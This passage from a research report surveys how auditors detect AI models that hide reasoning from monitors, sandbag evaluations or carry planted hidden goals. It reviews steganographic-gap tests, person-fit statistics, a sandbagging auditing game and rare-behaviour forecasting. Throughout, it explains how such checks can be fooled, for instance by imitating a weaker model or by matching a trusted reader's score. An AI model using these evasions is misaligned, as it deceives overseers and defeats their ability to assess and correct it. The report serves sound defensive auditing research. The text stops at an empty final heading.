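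Anthropic came to a similar view of its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. The company believes that the model gains a little from filler but can use it only for parallel calculations, not for a long chain of steps. It concluded that the model would be much worse at doing a complex task covertly than openly. In tests that asked the model to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote out long reasoning, up from roughly zero for earlier models.

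These limits offer more protection against an elaborate plot than against concealment spread across many small choices. A model might need pages of reasoning to plan the theft of its own files, but it needs almost none to describe a supplier a bit too warmly. Anthropic similarly cautions that subtle sandbagging may not require extensive step-by-step reasoning.

### Training that penalises what a model writes

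Developers could accidentally teach a model to disguise its reasoning. Suppose a model reasons openly about cheating on a task, and its developer penalises the words that reveal this without removing the reward for cheating. The model can then get the most reward by continuing to cheat and using different words.

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, using a small model with 3 billion parameters. One task was to track a coin through a series of flips, and training penalised certain strings that the model normally used for this. The model kept its method but substituted other strings. To test whether its answers depended on the substitutes, the researchers started its reasoning with one of them regardless of how the coin had landed. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%,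 barely better than guessing. With a neutral opening, it stayed at 98%. In another task, training penalised the use of characters' names, and the model learned to disguise even names it had not seen in training.

Whether this counts as steganography depends on who is reading. Skaf and colleagues say it does because their monitor could no longer detect the reasoning. But that monitor only checked for a list of forbidden strings, and a person would easily have seen what the model was doing, so Schulz and colleagues do not count it as hidden reasoning. The experiment is better evidence about what this kind of training rewards than about how well models can hide reasoning. The obvious precaution is to avoid rewarding or penalizing a model for what its reasoning says.

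Anthropic tries to avoid such training, but in 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the code that calculates rewards. The company does not know whether this significantly affected how the model reasons.

### Paraphrasing

An older defence is to have another model paraphrase a text before anyone uses it, in the hope of removing any message hidden in the choice of words. Researchers also use paraphrasing to test for such messages. If a model's reasoning helps less after rewording, the original wording may have carried information beyond its plain meaning.

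Anthropic applied such a test to Mythos Preview and found that paraphrasing the model's reasoning did not reduce its ability to solve mathematics problems. This is useful evidence that the model did not depend on hidden reasoning for mathematics, but weak evidence about other subjects.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out several ways the test can mislead. Some hidden messages survive paraphrasing, so the original and the reworded text may work equally well even though both contain the message. Anthropic's version of the test trains a fresh model on each set of texts, and that model may never learn the code. The test can also raise false alarms, because a careless paraphrase may drop a legitimate step or produce text that is harder to learn from.

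Paraphrasing is also least effective in cases like the packing puzzle, where hidden reasoning worked best. The model could hide reasoning in its choice of which packings to try, and a faithful paraphrase must keep those packings. Similarly, if the purchasing assistant signalled something through which three rivals it mentioned, rewording its sentences would leave the signal intact.

### Comparing two readers

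Anwar and colleagues look at who benefits from reading a text, rather than looking for oddities in it. A hidden message should help a reader who knows the code more than an equally capable reader who doesn't. They call this difference in benefit the *steganographic gap*.

Suppose the purchasing assistant summarises pairs of bids with the suppliers' names removed, and a second agent chooses between them. The company suspects that the summaries secretly reveal which bid comes from the favoured supplier. For each of 200 pairs, an auditor asks the second agent to guess which bid is the favoured supplier's, once without the summaries and once with them. The auditor then puts the same question to a trusted model of similar ability that has never worked with the assistant.

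| Reader | Correct without summaries | Correct with summaries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Trusted model | 50% | 58% | 8 points |

The gap is 40 − 8 = 32 percentage points. Dividing it by the second agent's 40-point gain gives a normalised gap of 0.8, so four fifths of the useful information was available only to the second agent. If both readers had reached 90%, the gap would be zero. The summaries would still reveal the supplier, but they would do so openly, and an ordinary monitor could detect it.

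This method measures a hidden message's effect on the reader, so it needs no estimate of what innocent text looks like and can work even against a perfectly secure message. The amount of hidden information matters little, because a single bit produces a large gap if the reader's decision depends on it.

But the gap is an average, so it shrinks if the assistant leaks the name only occasionally. If one summary in ten contained the signal, the second agent would gain 4 points and the trusted model 0.8, a gap of 3.2 points. Chance alone moves a measurement on 200 pairs by about 5 points. The auditor would need roughly 5,300 pairs to have a 95% chance of detecting the leak with a 5% false-alarm rate. A single correct guess would not prove there was a leak, since a reader with no information is right half the time.

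Anwar and colleagues checked the measure on three models that kept track of a coin. They had taught one model a small set of codewords to use in this task, another a larger set, and the third none.

| Model that wrote the text | Trusted reader | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Larger set of codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Larger set of codewords | Small set of codewords | 0.29 |
| Small set of codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |
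| Any | The same model | About 0 |

The gap also shrank when the trusted reader had more time to think about the text, because it began to work out the code. In another experiment, the gap was smaller for trusted readers from the same family as the suspect model than for readers from a newer family, which suggests that related models can partly read each other's codes. In the image experiments, detectors unlike the sender's worked better, so an overseer may want both a monitor that the suspect model can't predict and a closely related model that might understand what it writes.

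The gap does not measure bias that any reader can pick up. In a test on loan applications, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write positive summaries for applicants of one nationality and negative ones for another. An untrained model that read the summaries predicted the loan decisions as accurately as the trained model, with 88% correct, so there was no positive gap even though the tone was biased. The gap would also not detect a purchasing assistant whose slightly warm descriptions cost the company $50 an order, because those descriptions work by being understood by ordinary buyers.

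The gap can also be used to train a better paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the coded coin texts, rewarding it when the gap fell and penalising it when the rewriting changed the original model's answer. It nearly eliminated the gap by making the hidden information readable to the trusted model. A paraphraser trained without the gap as a target did not achieve this. Revealing the message is more useful to an overseer than erasing it, because the overseer also learns what was hidden. The result so far covers only one simple task with a handful of codewords.

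To use the method, an auditor must be able to intercept the text, show it to different readers and observe their responses without letting them act in the real world. The auditor must also ask the right question and know the correct answer. In one experiment, the same coded texts produced almost no gap between readers when the question was about the solution to a problem, but a large gap when it was about whether the model had noticed it was being tested. The test will not reveal a message that takes effect only months later.

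The result depends on which trusted reader serves as the baseline. A less capable reader may gain less from an innocent text than the receiving agent does, and that gap can look like a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several readers of different ability, and taking a gap more seriously if it persists with the strongest. For agents that have developed a code through long contact, a fresh copy of the receiving agent might be a good trusted reader, since it has the same abilities without the shared history.

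If the second agent realises what the auditor is measuring, it can guess badly on purpose to close the gap between its score and the trusted model's. Its safest course would be to do about as well as the trusted model, because ignoring the summaries altogether might look strange if it normally relies on them. Anwar and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the trusted model's identity secret or using several trusted models at once, so that the agent doesn't know what score to aim for.

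## Is deliberate underperformance easier to detect when it is uniform or selective?

An agent is *sandbagging* if it guesses badly on purpose so that an auditor underestimates it. Sandbagging is *uniform* if it affects every question and *selective* if it affects only some. For example, the company might use an exam to decide how much its purchasing assistant may spend without approval. The assistant could do somewhat worse on every question, or it could fail only the questions about overpriced bids, so that later overpayments look like honest mistakes. The stakes are higher when developers test whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

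Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* points out that a sandbagging model performs worse than an honest one. Most other worries about misaligned models involve a model that performs as well as an honest one, or even scores better, while pursuing something else. An overseer can measure a sandbagging model's shortfall, but only relative to what the model can really do, which may be unknown, as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes.

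Selective sandbagging is easier to detect when the overseer can compare a model's answers across questions of known difficulty, and uniform sandbagging when the overseer has an honest earlier score or can train the model on one task and see whether it improves on others. When researchers built models to fool auditors, the auditors did worse than chance.

### Which questions a model fails

*Item response theory*, a set of methods from educational and psychological testing, separates the ability of the test-taker from the difficulty of the questions. In its two-parameter version, a test-taker of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

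P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability level at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, controls how sharply that chance rises with ability. Statisticians estimate these numbers from the answers of many test-takers.

Suppose a longer exam has shown that two test-takers both have an ability of 0. Each now answers three of these five questions correctly. Every question has a discrimination of 1.

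| Difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Weight | First test-taker | Second test-taker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 2 | Right | Wrong |
| −1 | 73% | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | Right | Right |
| 1 | 27% | −1 | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | 12% | −2 | Wrong | Right |

The scores are equal, but the first pattern is about 400 times as likely as the second. A *person-fit statistic* measures how unusual a pattern of answers is. One of the most popular, l_z, gives each question a weight of log(P/(1 − P)), which is positive for questions the test-taker should get right and negative for those they should get wrong. The weights of the first test-taker's correct answers add up to 3, and those of the second to −3. The average total for this ability is 1.99, with a standard deviation of 1.11. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives an l_z of 0.9 for the first test-taker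 and −4.5 for the second, who is failing easy questions while passing hard ones.

In practice, the auditor usually has to estimate ability from the same answers. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, explains that this makes the test too lenient because the estimate is fitted to the answers, so l_z varies less than a standard normal score, even on long tests. An auditor who takes the cutoff from a normal table will raise fewer false alarms than intended and miss more sandbaggers. The auditor can instead use a correction Tom Snijders published in 2001 or set the cutoff from the scores of ordinary models.

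### Two ways of doing worse everywhere

Whether person-fit can detect uniform sandbagging depends on how the model does it. Suppose a strong model with an ability of 2 answers 100 questions, 20 at each of the five difficulties. It could score about 40% either by spoiling a random half of its correct answers or by answering as a weaker model would.

| Difficulty | Honest | Spoils half at random | Imitates a weaker model |
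|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 49% | 81% |
| −1 | 95% | 48% | 61% |
| 0 | 88% | 44% | 36% |
| 1 | 73% | 37% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 7% |
| Typical l_z | About 0 | About −5 | About 0 |

A model that spoils its answers at random is easy to detect because it fails far too many easy questions for its score. People who feign memory problems make the same mistake. *The Multi-Level Pattern Memory Test (MPMT)* describes a check for this that psychologists call a performance curve. Patients with real memory problems do worse as the questions get harder, while feigners tend to do about equally well on easy and hard questions, because they don't know the normal pattern or can't reproduce it.

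Person-fit statistics cannot detect a model that imitates a weaker one well, however long the test is, because its answers follow the same distribution as an honest weaker model's. The auditor would need outside evidence that the model is more capable than its answers suggest.

Selective sandbagging can also escape detection if the model deliberately fails the hardest questions. A model that could answer all five questions in the first example but deliberately failed the two hardest would show the same unremarkable pattern as the first test-taker. If the questions about dangerous skills are the hardest on the test, selective sandbagging will look like an ordinary lack of ability. Auditors can reduce this risk by including easy questions about the dangerous subject and hard questions about harmless ones.

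### Person-fit on language models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tests these ideas on prompted models. The researchers estimated the difficulty and discrimination of 196 questions from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests where refusal counts as the correct answer. They then told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. This makes a model look safer than it is, so its estimated "ability" rises instead of falling. It isn't underperformance in the ordinary sense, but it creates a similar problem for the auditor because the score doesn't reflect the model's normal behaviour.

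The extra caution applied to every question (uniform), only to the category of harm the model normally handled worst (targeted), or only to questions containing a trigger phrase (triggered). The researchers worded the instruction in three ways: plainly, as a persona, and with an incentive. They flagged a run if its l_z was lower than that of 90% of 171 ordinary models, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 10%. That cutoff was −0.87, compared with −1.28 for a standard normal distribution, which fits Sinharay's point that l_z varies less than a normal score.

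| Instruction | Targeted runs flagged | Triggered runs flagged | Uniform runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Persona | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Incentive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 90% | 97% | 35% |

The percentages are rough because each column has only about 30 runs. If the runs are independent, the true rate for uniform runs could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 55%. The gap between uniform and selective runs is still much too large to be due to chance. The choice of category probably helped the auditor in the targeted runs, because a model that suddenly refuses everything in its weakest category passes hard questions while still failing easier ones elsewhere.

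A second test catches most of what person-fit misses. It estimates the model's ability from 40 questions and compares it with an earlier estimate for the same model. The uniform instruction raised ability by a median of 1.69, enough to raise the chance of refusing from 50% to 84% on a question with a discrimination of 1. The selective instructions raised ability by only 0.24 to 0.35. The comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of runs in every scope. Because either test can flag a run, the combined false-alarm rate is at least 10%.

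The second test needs a record of the model's honest performance. A new model has no record, and if a model has sandbagged since its first evaluation, its record is misleading, which is the baseline problem again. Performance can also change for reasons other than sandbagging. When the researchers retested one commercially hosted model after two months, its scores differed on 33.6% of the questions in a test of truthfulness, compared with about 2% expected by chance. The company hosting it may have changed the model or the software that ran it.

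Models can also produce odd answer patterns without deliberately underperforming. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied a person-fit statistic, l_z, to ordinary models taking medical exams. Weak models that got three or more very hard questions right mostly fell below the threshold for misfit, although nobody had told them to hide anything. They may have guessed luckily or seen those questions in training. A low l_z is therefore little more than a reason to investigate a model.

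The high detection rates also come from models that were following a simple instruction. Nobody had trained them to evade the tests, and the researchers acknowledge that scheming models might be harder to catch.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

Psychologists have another test for people who feign memory loss or blindness. They ask questions with two possible answers, so someone who doesn't know the answers will get about half right by guessing. Someone who gets only 35 out of 100 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, because a guesser would score that low less than 0.2% of the time. This *below-chance* test doesn't require an estimate of the person's true ability, which makes it attractive for testing AI models too.

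Checking for below-chance scores misses many fakers. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that a substantial proportion deliberately randomise their answers, which keeps their scores near chance. A model that knows most of the answers could also hide a great deal of ability and still score above chance. If it can correctly answer 80% of questions with ten options but deliberately gets half of those wrong, it still scores 40%, compared with 10% for guessing.

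In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the test on three small language models. Each model was told to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model, then answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

The instruction to underperform had little effect on two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Llama-3-8B scored lower, but apparently because it favoured certain positions in the list of options, not because it avoided correct answers. It chose option E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points when it was told to underperform.

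The models that ignored the instruction could still avoid correct answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the least likely option, Qwen's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4%. The test therefore failed because of how these small models interpreted "underperform". A more capable model might work out the right answers and avoid them, which the test could detect, but the test would fail if the model stopped at a believable score.

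No single choice of E is suspicious, but a different test, one on the pooled distribution of answers, would easily detect Llama's habit. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli rotated the options so that every position held different content. The model still chose E 49.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% before the rotation. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was in position E and 4.3% when it was in position A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly.

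So far, this pattern has appeared clearly in only one small model. The test's false-alarm rate is unknown, because other stressful prompts might produce the same pattern in a model that is not deliberately underperforming. The test may also become less useful as models improve, since it relies on models getting questions wrong in a crude way.

### An auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a harder trial of detection methods with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks, without knowing how many sandbaggers there were. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model,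 and give understandable evidence for each accusation.

The red team made the sandbaggers by *password-locking*, or training a model to underperform unless its input contains a particular signal, the password. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the model still has the ability. The rules required each sandbagger to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one task.

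Both sandbaggers started as Llama-3.3-70B, and the red team trained them to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar imitated it across many tasks, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises in which it used software tools. The red team expected Cedar's scores to look natural because they were uniformly low, and Oak to be hard to catch because the blue team would have so little to examine.

The three benign models also had quirks. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look like a larger model. For comparison, the blue team also had an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B that it knew to be honest.

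In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged broadly | 25% | 96% |
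| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Flipping a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. The scoring rules probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its probabilities, but its underlying judgments were also wrong. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

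Even when the blue team correctly concluded that Oak was sandbagging, it relied partly on the wrong evidence. Oak was sandbagging on the hacking exercises, which the team gave a 75% probability, but the team gave a higher probability, 92%, to sandbagging on a set of reasoning puzzles, where there was none.

#### Why reading and prompting failed

The same methods had done fairly well in a practice game against simpler models. One of those sandbaggers had learned from examples of a model following instructions to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. Cedar had instead learned to match the probabilities that a genuinely weaker model gave to each possible next word. Its wrong answers looked like that model's, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in them.

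Meanwhile, benign models drew suspicion. An AI agent that analysed Baobab's transcripts found the model's 49.9% accuracy on difficult science questions suspiciously close to 50%. Yew was functionally the same model as the honest reference, but the blue team suspected it because it repeated commands that had already failed, and they expected a larger model to do better.

Prompts designed to bring out hidden ability were no more reliable. Some benign models improved more than Cedar did, sometimes after irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses, and different benign models responded to different prompts. The honest reference model was therefore a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

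#### What the probes found

The blue team also used probes that researchers had trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. The probes gave Cedar clearly higher scores on many tasks. These scores fell when the researchers later supplied Cedar's password, so the probes had probably detected something related to the sandbagging. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

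There were reasons for caution. Double negatives and repeated answer options set off the probes in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger, more varied set. Both problems were errors in the baseline that made it more likely an innocent model would be accused.

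The probes failed on Oak. Its probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. Probes trained on examples of sandbagging also missed Oak's sandbagging. The red team had expected deception probes to perform poorly on the hacking exercises, because a model can fail at them without saying anything false.

### Training the model to do its best

The most useful method in the game was to train each suspect model on a single correct solution to the task. The blue team took a solution written by one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, trained the suspect on it repeatedly, and kept the version that improved most. They caught Cedar this way because its scores rose above the level that its password unlocked, with the largest gains on the tasks where it had been sandbagging most.

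Oak escaped detection because the blue team ran out of time to train it on a hacking exercise. Taylor and colleagues did this training after the game, and a single example raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

#### Training on other tasks

During the game, the blue team hoped that training a model on one task would reveal sandbagging on another. This worked with Cedar, whose scores rose by 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 points at tic-tac-toe after training on a single worked science question. But training Oak on reasoning puzzles or ordinary programming did not improve its score on the hacking exercises.

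Cedar probably had one general habit, imitating a weaker model, which was active during nearly every task. Training it to answer properly on one kind of task therefore weakened the habit on the others too. Oak's habit became active only when its instructions described software tools in the usual format. Training on science questions or puzzles never activated the habit, so it didn't weaken it. The blue team took the lack of improvement as evidence that Oak was benign and lowered the probability it gave to Oak deliberately underperforming from 93% to 49%.

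Selective sandbagging was thus harder to catch than broad sandbagging in the game, the reverse of the person-fit result. The difference can be explained by what the auditor compares. Person-fit compares a model's answers across questions within one test, using 171 other models' results to estimate how hard each question is. Oak did badly in a believable way throughout the hacking exercises and normally on everything else, so within the hacking test it was a uniform sandbagger. To see that it was selective, an auditor would have to know how good at hacking a model with Oak's other skills should be, which is hard to judge because models vary a lot in what they are good at. Person-fit would probably have missed Cedar as well, since Cedar's answers followed the pattern of a real small model.

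An exam that tests the purchasing assistant only on overpriced bids could therefore miss sandbagging that a broader exam would reveal. The broader exam helps only if the company has results from enough other models to know which scores usually go together.

#### Restoring ability is easier than proving guilt

Training on one example from the right task fully restored the performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved benign models too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the honest reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning puzzles. A benign model may do badly because it misunderstands the format or uses a poor method, and one good example can fix either problem. Keeping the best of many trained versions also inflates every gain a little, because some of the improvement is luck.

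The size of the gain from training is therefore a poor measure of deliberate underperformance. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points, while training raised it by 35. At tic-tac-toe, training brought most models close to a perfect score because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the moves in the example.

A developer deciding which safeguards a model needs may not have to know whether it was sandbagging or just needed an example. If the model can do something dangerous after a little training, the developer should treat it as capable either way, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for the short term. But to find out whether the model is pursuing a hidden goal, the developer still needs to tell the two apart, because a model that hid its ability on this test may be deceptive elsewhere.

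The approach needs a correct example, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Developers can instead reward the model's own good attempts, but a model could defeat this by *exploration hacking*, or underperforming so consistently that there are hardly any good attempts to reward. A model might also perform well whenever it recognises training and sandbag elsewhere. Password-locked models do neither, so real sandbaggers may be harder to restore to full performance.

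Another experiment from the same project shows that results depend heavily on how researchers create the sandbagging model. *Fuzzing* adds random noise to the numbers inside a model to try to disrupt the sandbagging more than the ability. In models that were only prompted to sandbag, the best level of noise typically doubled the score. In the password-locked models, it raised scores by an average of 9% on tasks where they were sandbagging and 4% where they weren't. The person-fit results came from prompted models, so they may also overstate how well that method works on other sandbagging models.

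### Later tests

Asking a model whether it sandbags is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models from the auditing games and to ordinary models. Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 3 of 11 questions. It agreed that it had been trained to imitate a weaker model and that it sandbagged on hacking exercises with tools, which is what the red team had trained Cedar and Oak to do. Llama-3.1-8B gave 6 false confessions.

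Reading the model's reasoning works better when the model has to decide to sandbag. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers used prompts to make GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B underperform, then examined 2,419 cases. They looked for signs of sandbagging in the written reasoning and tested whether replacing that reasoning restored the correct answer. The sandbagging was at least partly in the reasoning in every case. Cedar and Oak didn't need to reason about whether to sandbag, because the red team had trained them to do it.

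More capable models may be able to write misleading reasoning. *Option-Order Randomisation* cites a 2025 experiment in which frontier models sandbagged undetected 16% to 36% of the time, despite a monitor of their reasoning, by inventing false explanations for their answers. It is unclear whether probes can catch what such monitors miss. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes' performance varies between models and generalises poorly across kinds of deception. None of these experiments repeats the auditing game with a current frontier model.

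*Propensities Please* tests for sandbagging without needing to know the model's true ability. It gives a model data-analysis questions with and without a note saying that the model has answered 10 questions correctly so far, and that any model with more than 10 correct answers will lose its ability to sabotage research. A system prompt has already given the model a reason to keep that ability. If the model does worse with the note, the drop in its score is an estimate of how much it is sandbagging.

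An auditor of the purchasing assistant could do the same by asking it identical questions about overpriced bids, sometimes as routine work and sometimes in an exam that decides the assistant's spending limit. Its performance on routine work then serves as the baseline. But if the assistant suspects that the routine questions are also a test and underperforms on both, the difference disappears.

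## How likely is an audit to find a goal that shows itself rarely?

A hidden goal might affect only one task in a million, so random testing will almost certainly miss it. The auditor usually doesn't know what kind of task to look for, whereas an auditor testing for sandbagging knows which test the model may be failing on purpose. In experiments, auditors did better when they could guess what the goal was about, and some newer methods can detect traces of a goal without reproducing the situation that triggers it.

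### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the purchasing assistant passes 10,000 tests without a visible failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which is close to exp(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a failure rate above 3/n would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call the 95% upper bound of 3/n the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

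For 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. A model failing at that rate would fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. A model that fails once in a million uses would have a 99% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and would then fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. To show with the same confidence that a model would average less than one failure in a billion uses, testers would need three billion clean tests.

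The bound covers only failures that the tester can recognise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the same rule for medical trials, advises asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. A reviewer who can't spot a $50 overcharge could pass 10,000 orders that all contain one. The bound also applies only to how often failures happen, not to how much they cost. An assistant that steers one order in 10,000 has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests, and the order it steers could be a $500,000 contract.

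A more serious problem is that the bound applies only to the failure rate under test conditions. If the model behaves honestly because it recognises a test, that test provides no information about real use. If it recognises 99% of 10,000 tests, only the other 100 count, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, and more tests of the same kind won't provide one. A trigger can cause the same problem even if the model doesn't know it is being tested. If the assistant favours a supplier only in contracts with one hospital, tests that never mention that hospital won't reveal the bias, however many are run.

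Auditors can improve their chances by choosing tests deliberately. If they suspect that the model misbehaves on large contracts, 300 clean tests on large contracts would put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for those orders. If one order in 10,000 is a large contract, failures on large contracts would then affect at most about one order in a million. Random testing would need three million clean orders to establish the same bound.

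### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A tester normally asks a question once and records whether the answer was bad. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it would produce a bad answer on any one attempt. This gives more information because two questions can both get harmless answers even if one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a bad answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance.

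Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of questions. They take the ten highest in a test set, convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the fraction of questions that score at least as high. They then extend the line to forecast the highest probability in a larger set. Under this fit, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor.

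Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−6. The tenfold increase in questions has shrunk the exponent to three quarters of its size. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast is 10^−4.5, or about one in 32,000, for 10,000 questions and about 10^−3.4, or one in 2,400, for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they falsely reassure the developer.

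They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

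These are good results for small test sets, but the simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. The method also assumes that test questions and real questions come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they don't. The method probably works best for behaviour that becomes gradually more likely as questions become more like the dangerous ones. A goal with a sharp trigger might have an elicitation probability near zero on every test question and near one when the trigger is present, so the ten highest probabilities would give no warning.

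Researchers are also looking for ways to measure tiny probabilities with less computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where simple sampling takes too much computation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's simulations of real use also become imprecise when a behaviour is rare enough. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts sampling towards half-written answers that seem to be leading to the rare behaviour. This saves effort when a prompt can produce the behaviour, but it can't add a trigger that the prompt lacks.

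### Blind audits of planted goals

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced blind audits of language models with planted goals in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to seek high scores in ways its developers did not intend and to hide that objective. Three of the four teams that audited the model found it. Human teams can't repeat the audit once they know the answer, so later researchers used AI agents instead.

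*AuditBench* extends this to 14 behaviours. In the main experiments, an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could always chat with the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much each additional tool helped. In the batch methods below, a helper model wrote many varied prompts at once.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviours identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
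| Batches in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Batches in which the helper writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools reduced success by distracting the investigator. The models that were meant to become more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Investigators with Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without. The batch methods helped most with models that had learned the goal from documents describing the behaviour. With the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing, no tool improved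 on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

#### Broad and narrow behaviours

Chat alone was enough to reliably identify flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, which appear in many ordinary answers. Results varied much more for behaviours that appear only in particular situations. The last two rows of this table cover only models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing.

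| Planted behaviour | Chat alone | With another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 (Petri) |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 (Petri) |
| Criticises AI regulation when discussing specific laws | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 (raw text) |
| Gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback | Rarely | 15 of 16 (user messages) |

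The important difference seems to be how likely the investigator is to create the right situation by accident. The concern for animals is narrow in principle, but many ordinary topics, such as food, can bring it up. By contrast, few investigators would think to pose as an Anthropic researcher.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) measured how often some of the same models showed their behaviours in answers to general requests. The rates ranged from over 80% for flattery to about 0.01% for favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. At 0.01%, an auditor would need about 30,000 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

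Investigators may see a sign of the goal and not recognise it. One model's planted behaviour was to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for eagerness to please the user.

### When a hint about the target helps

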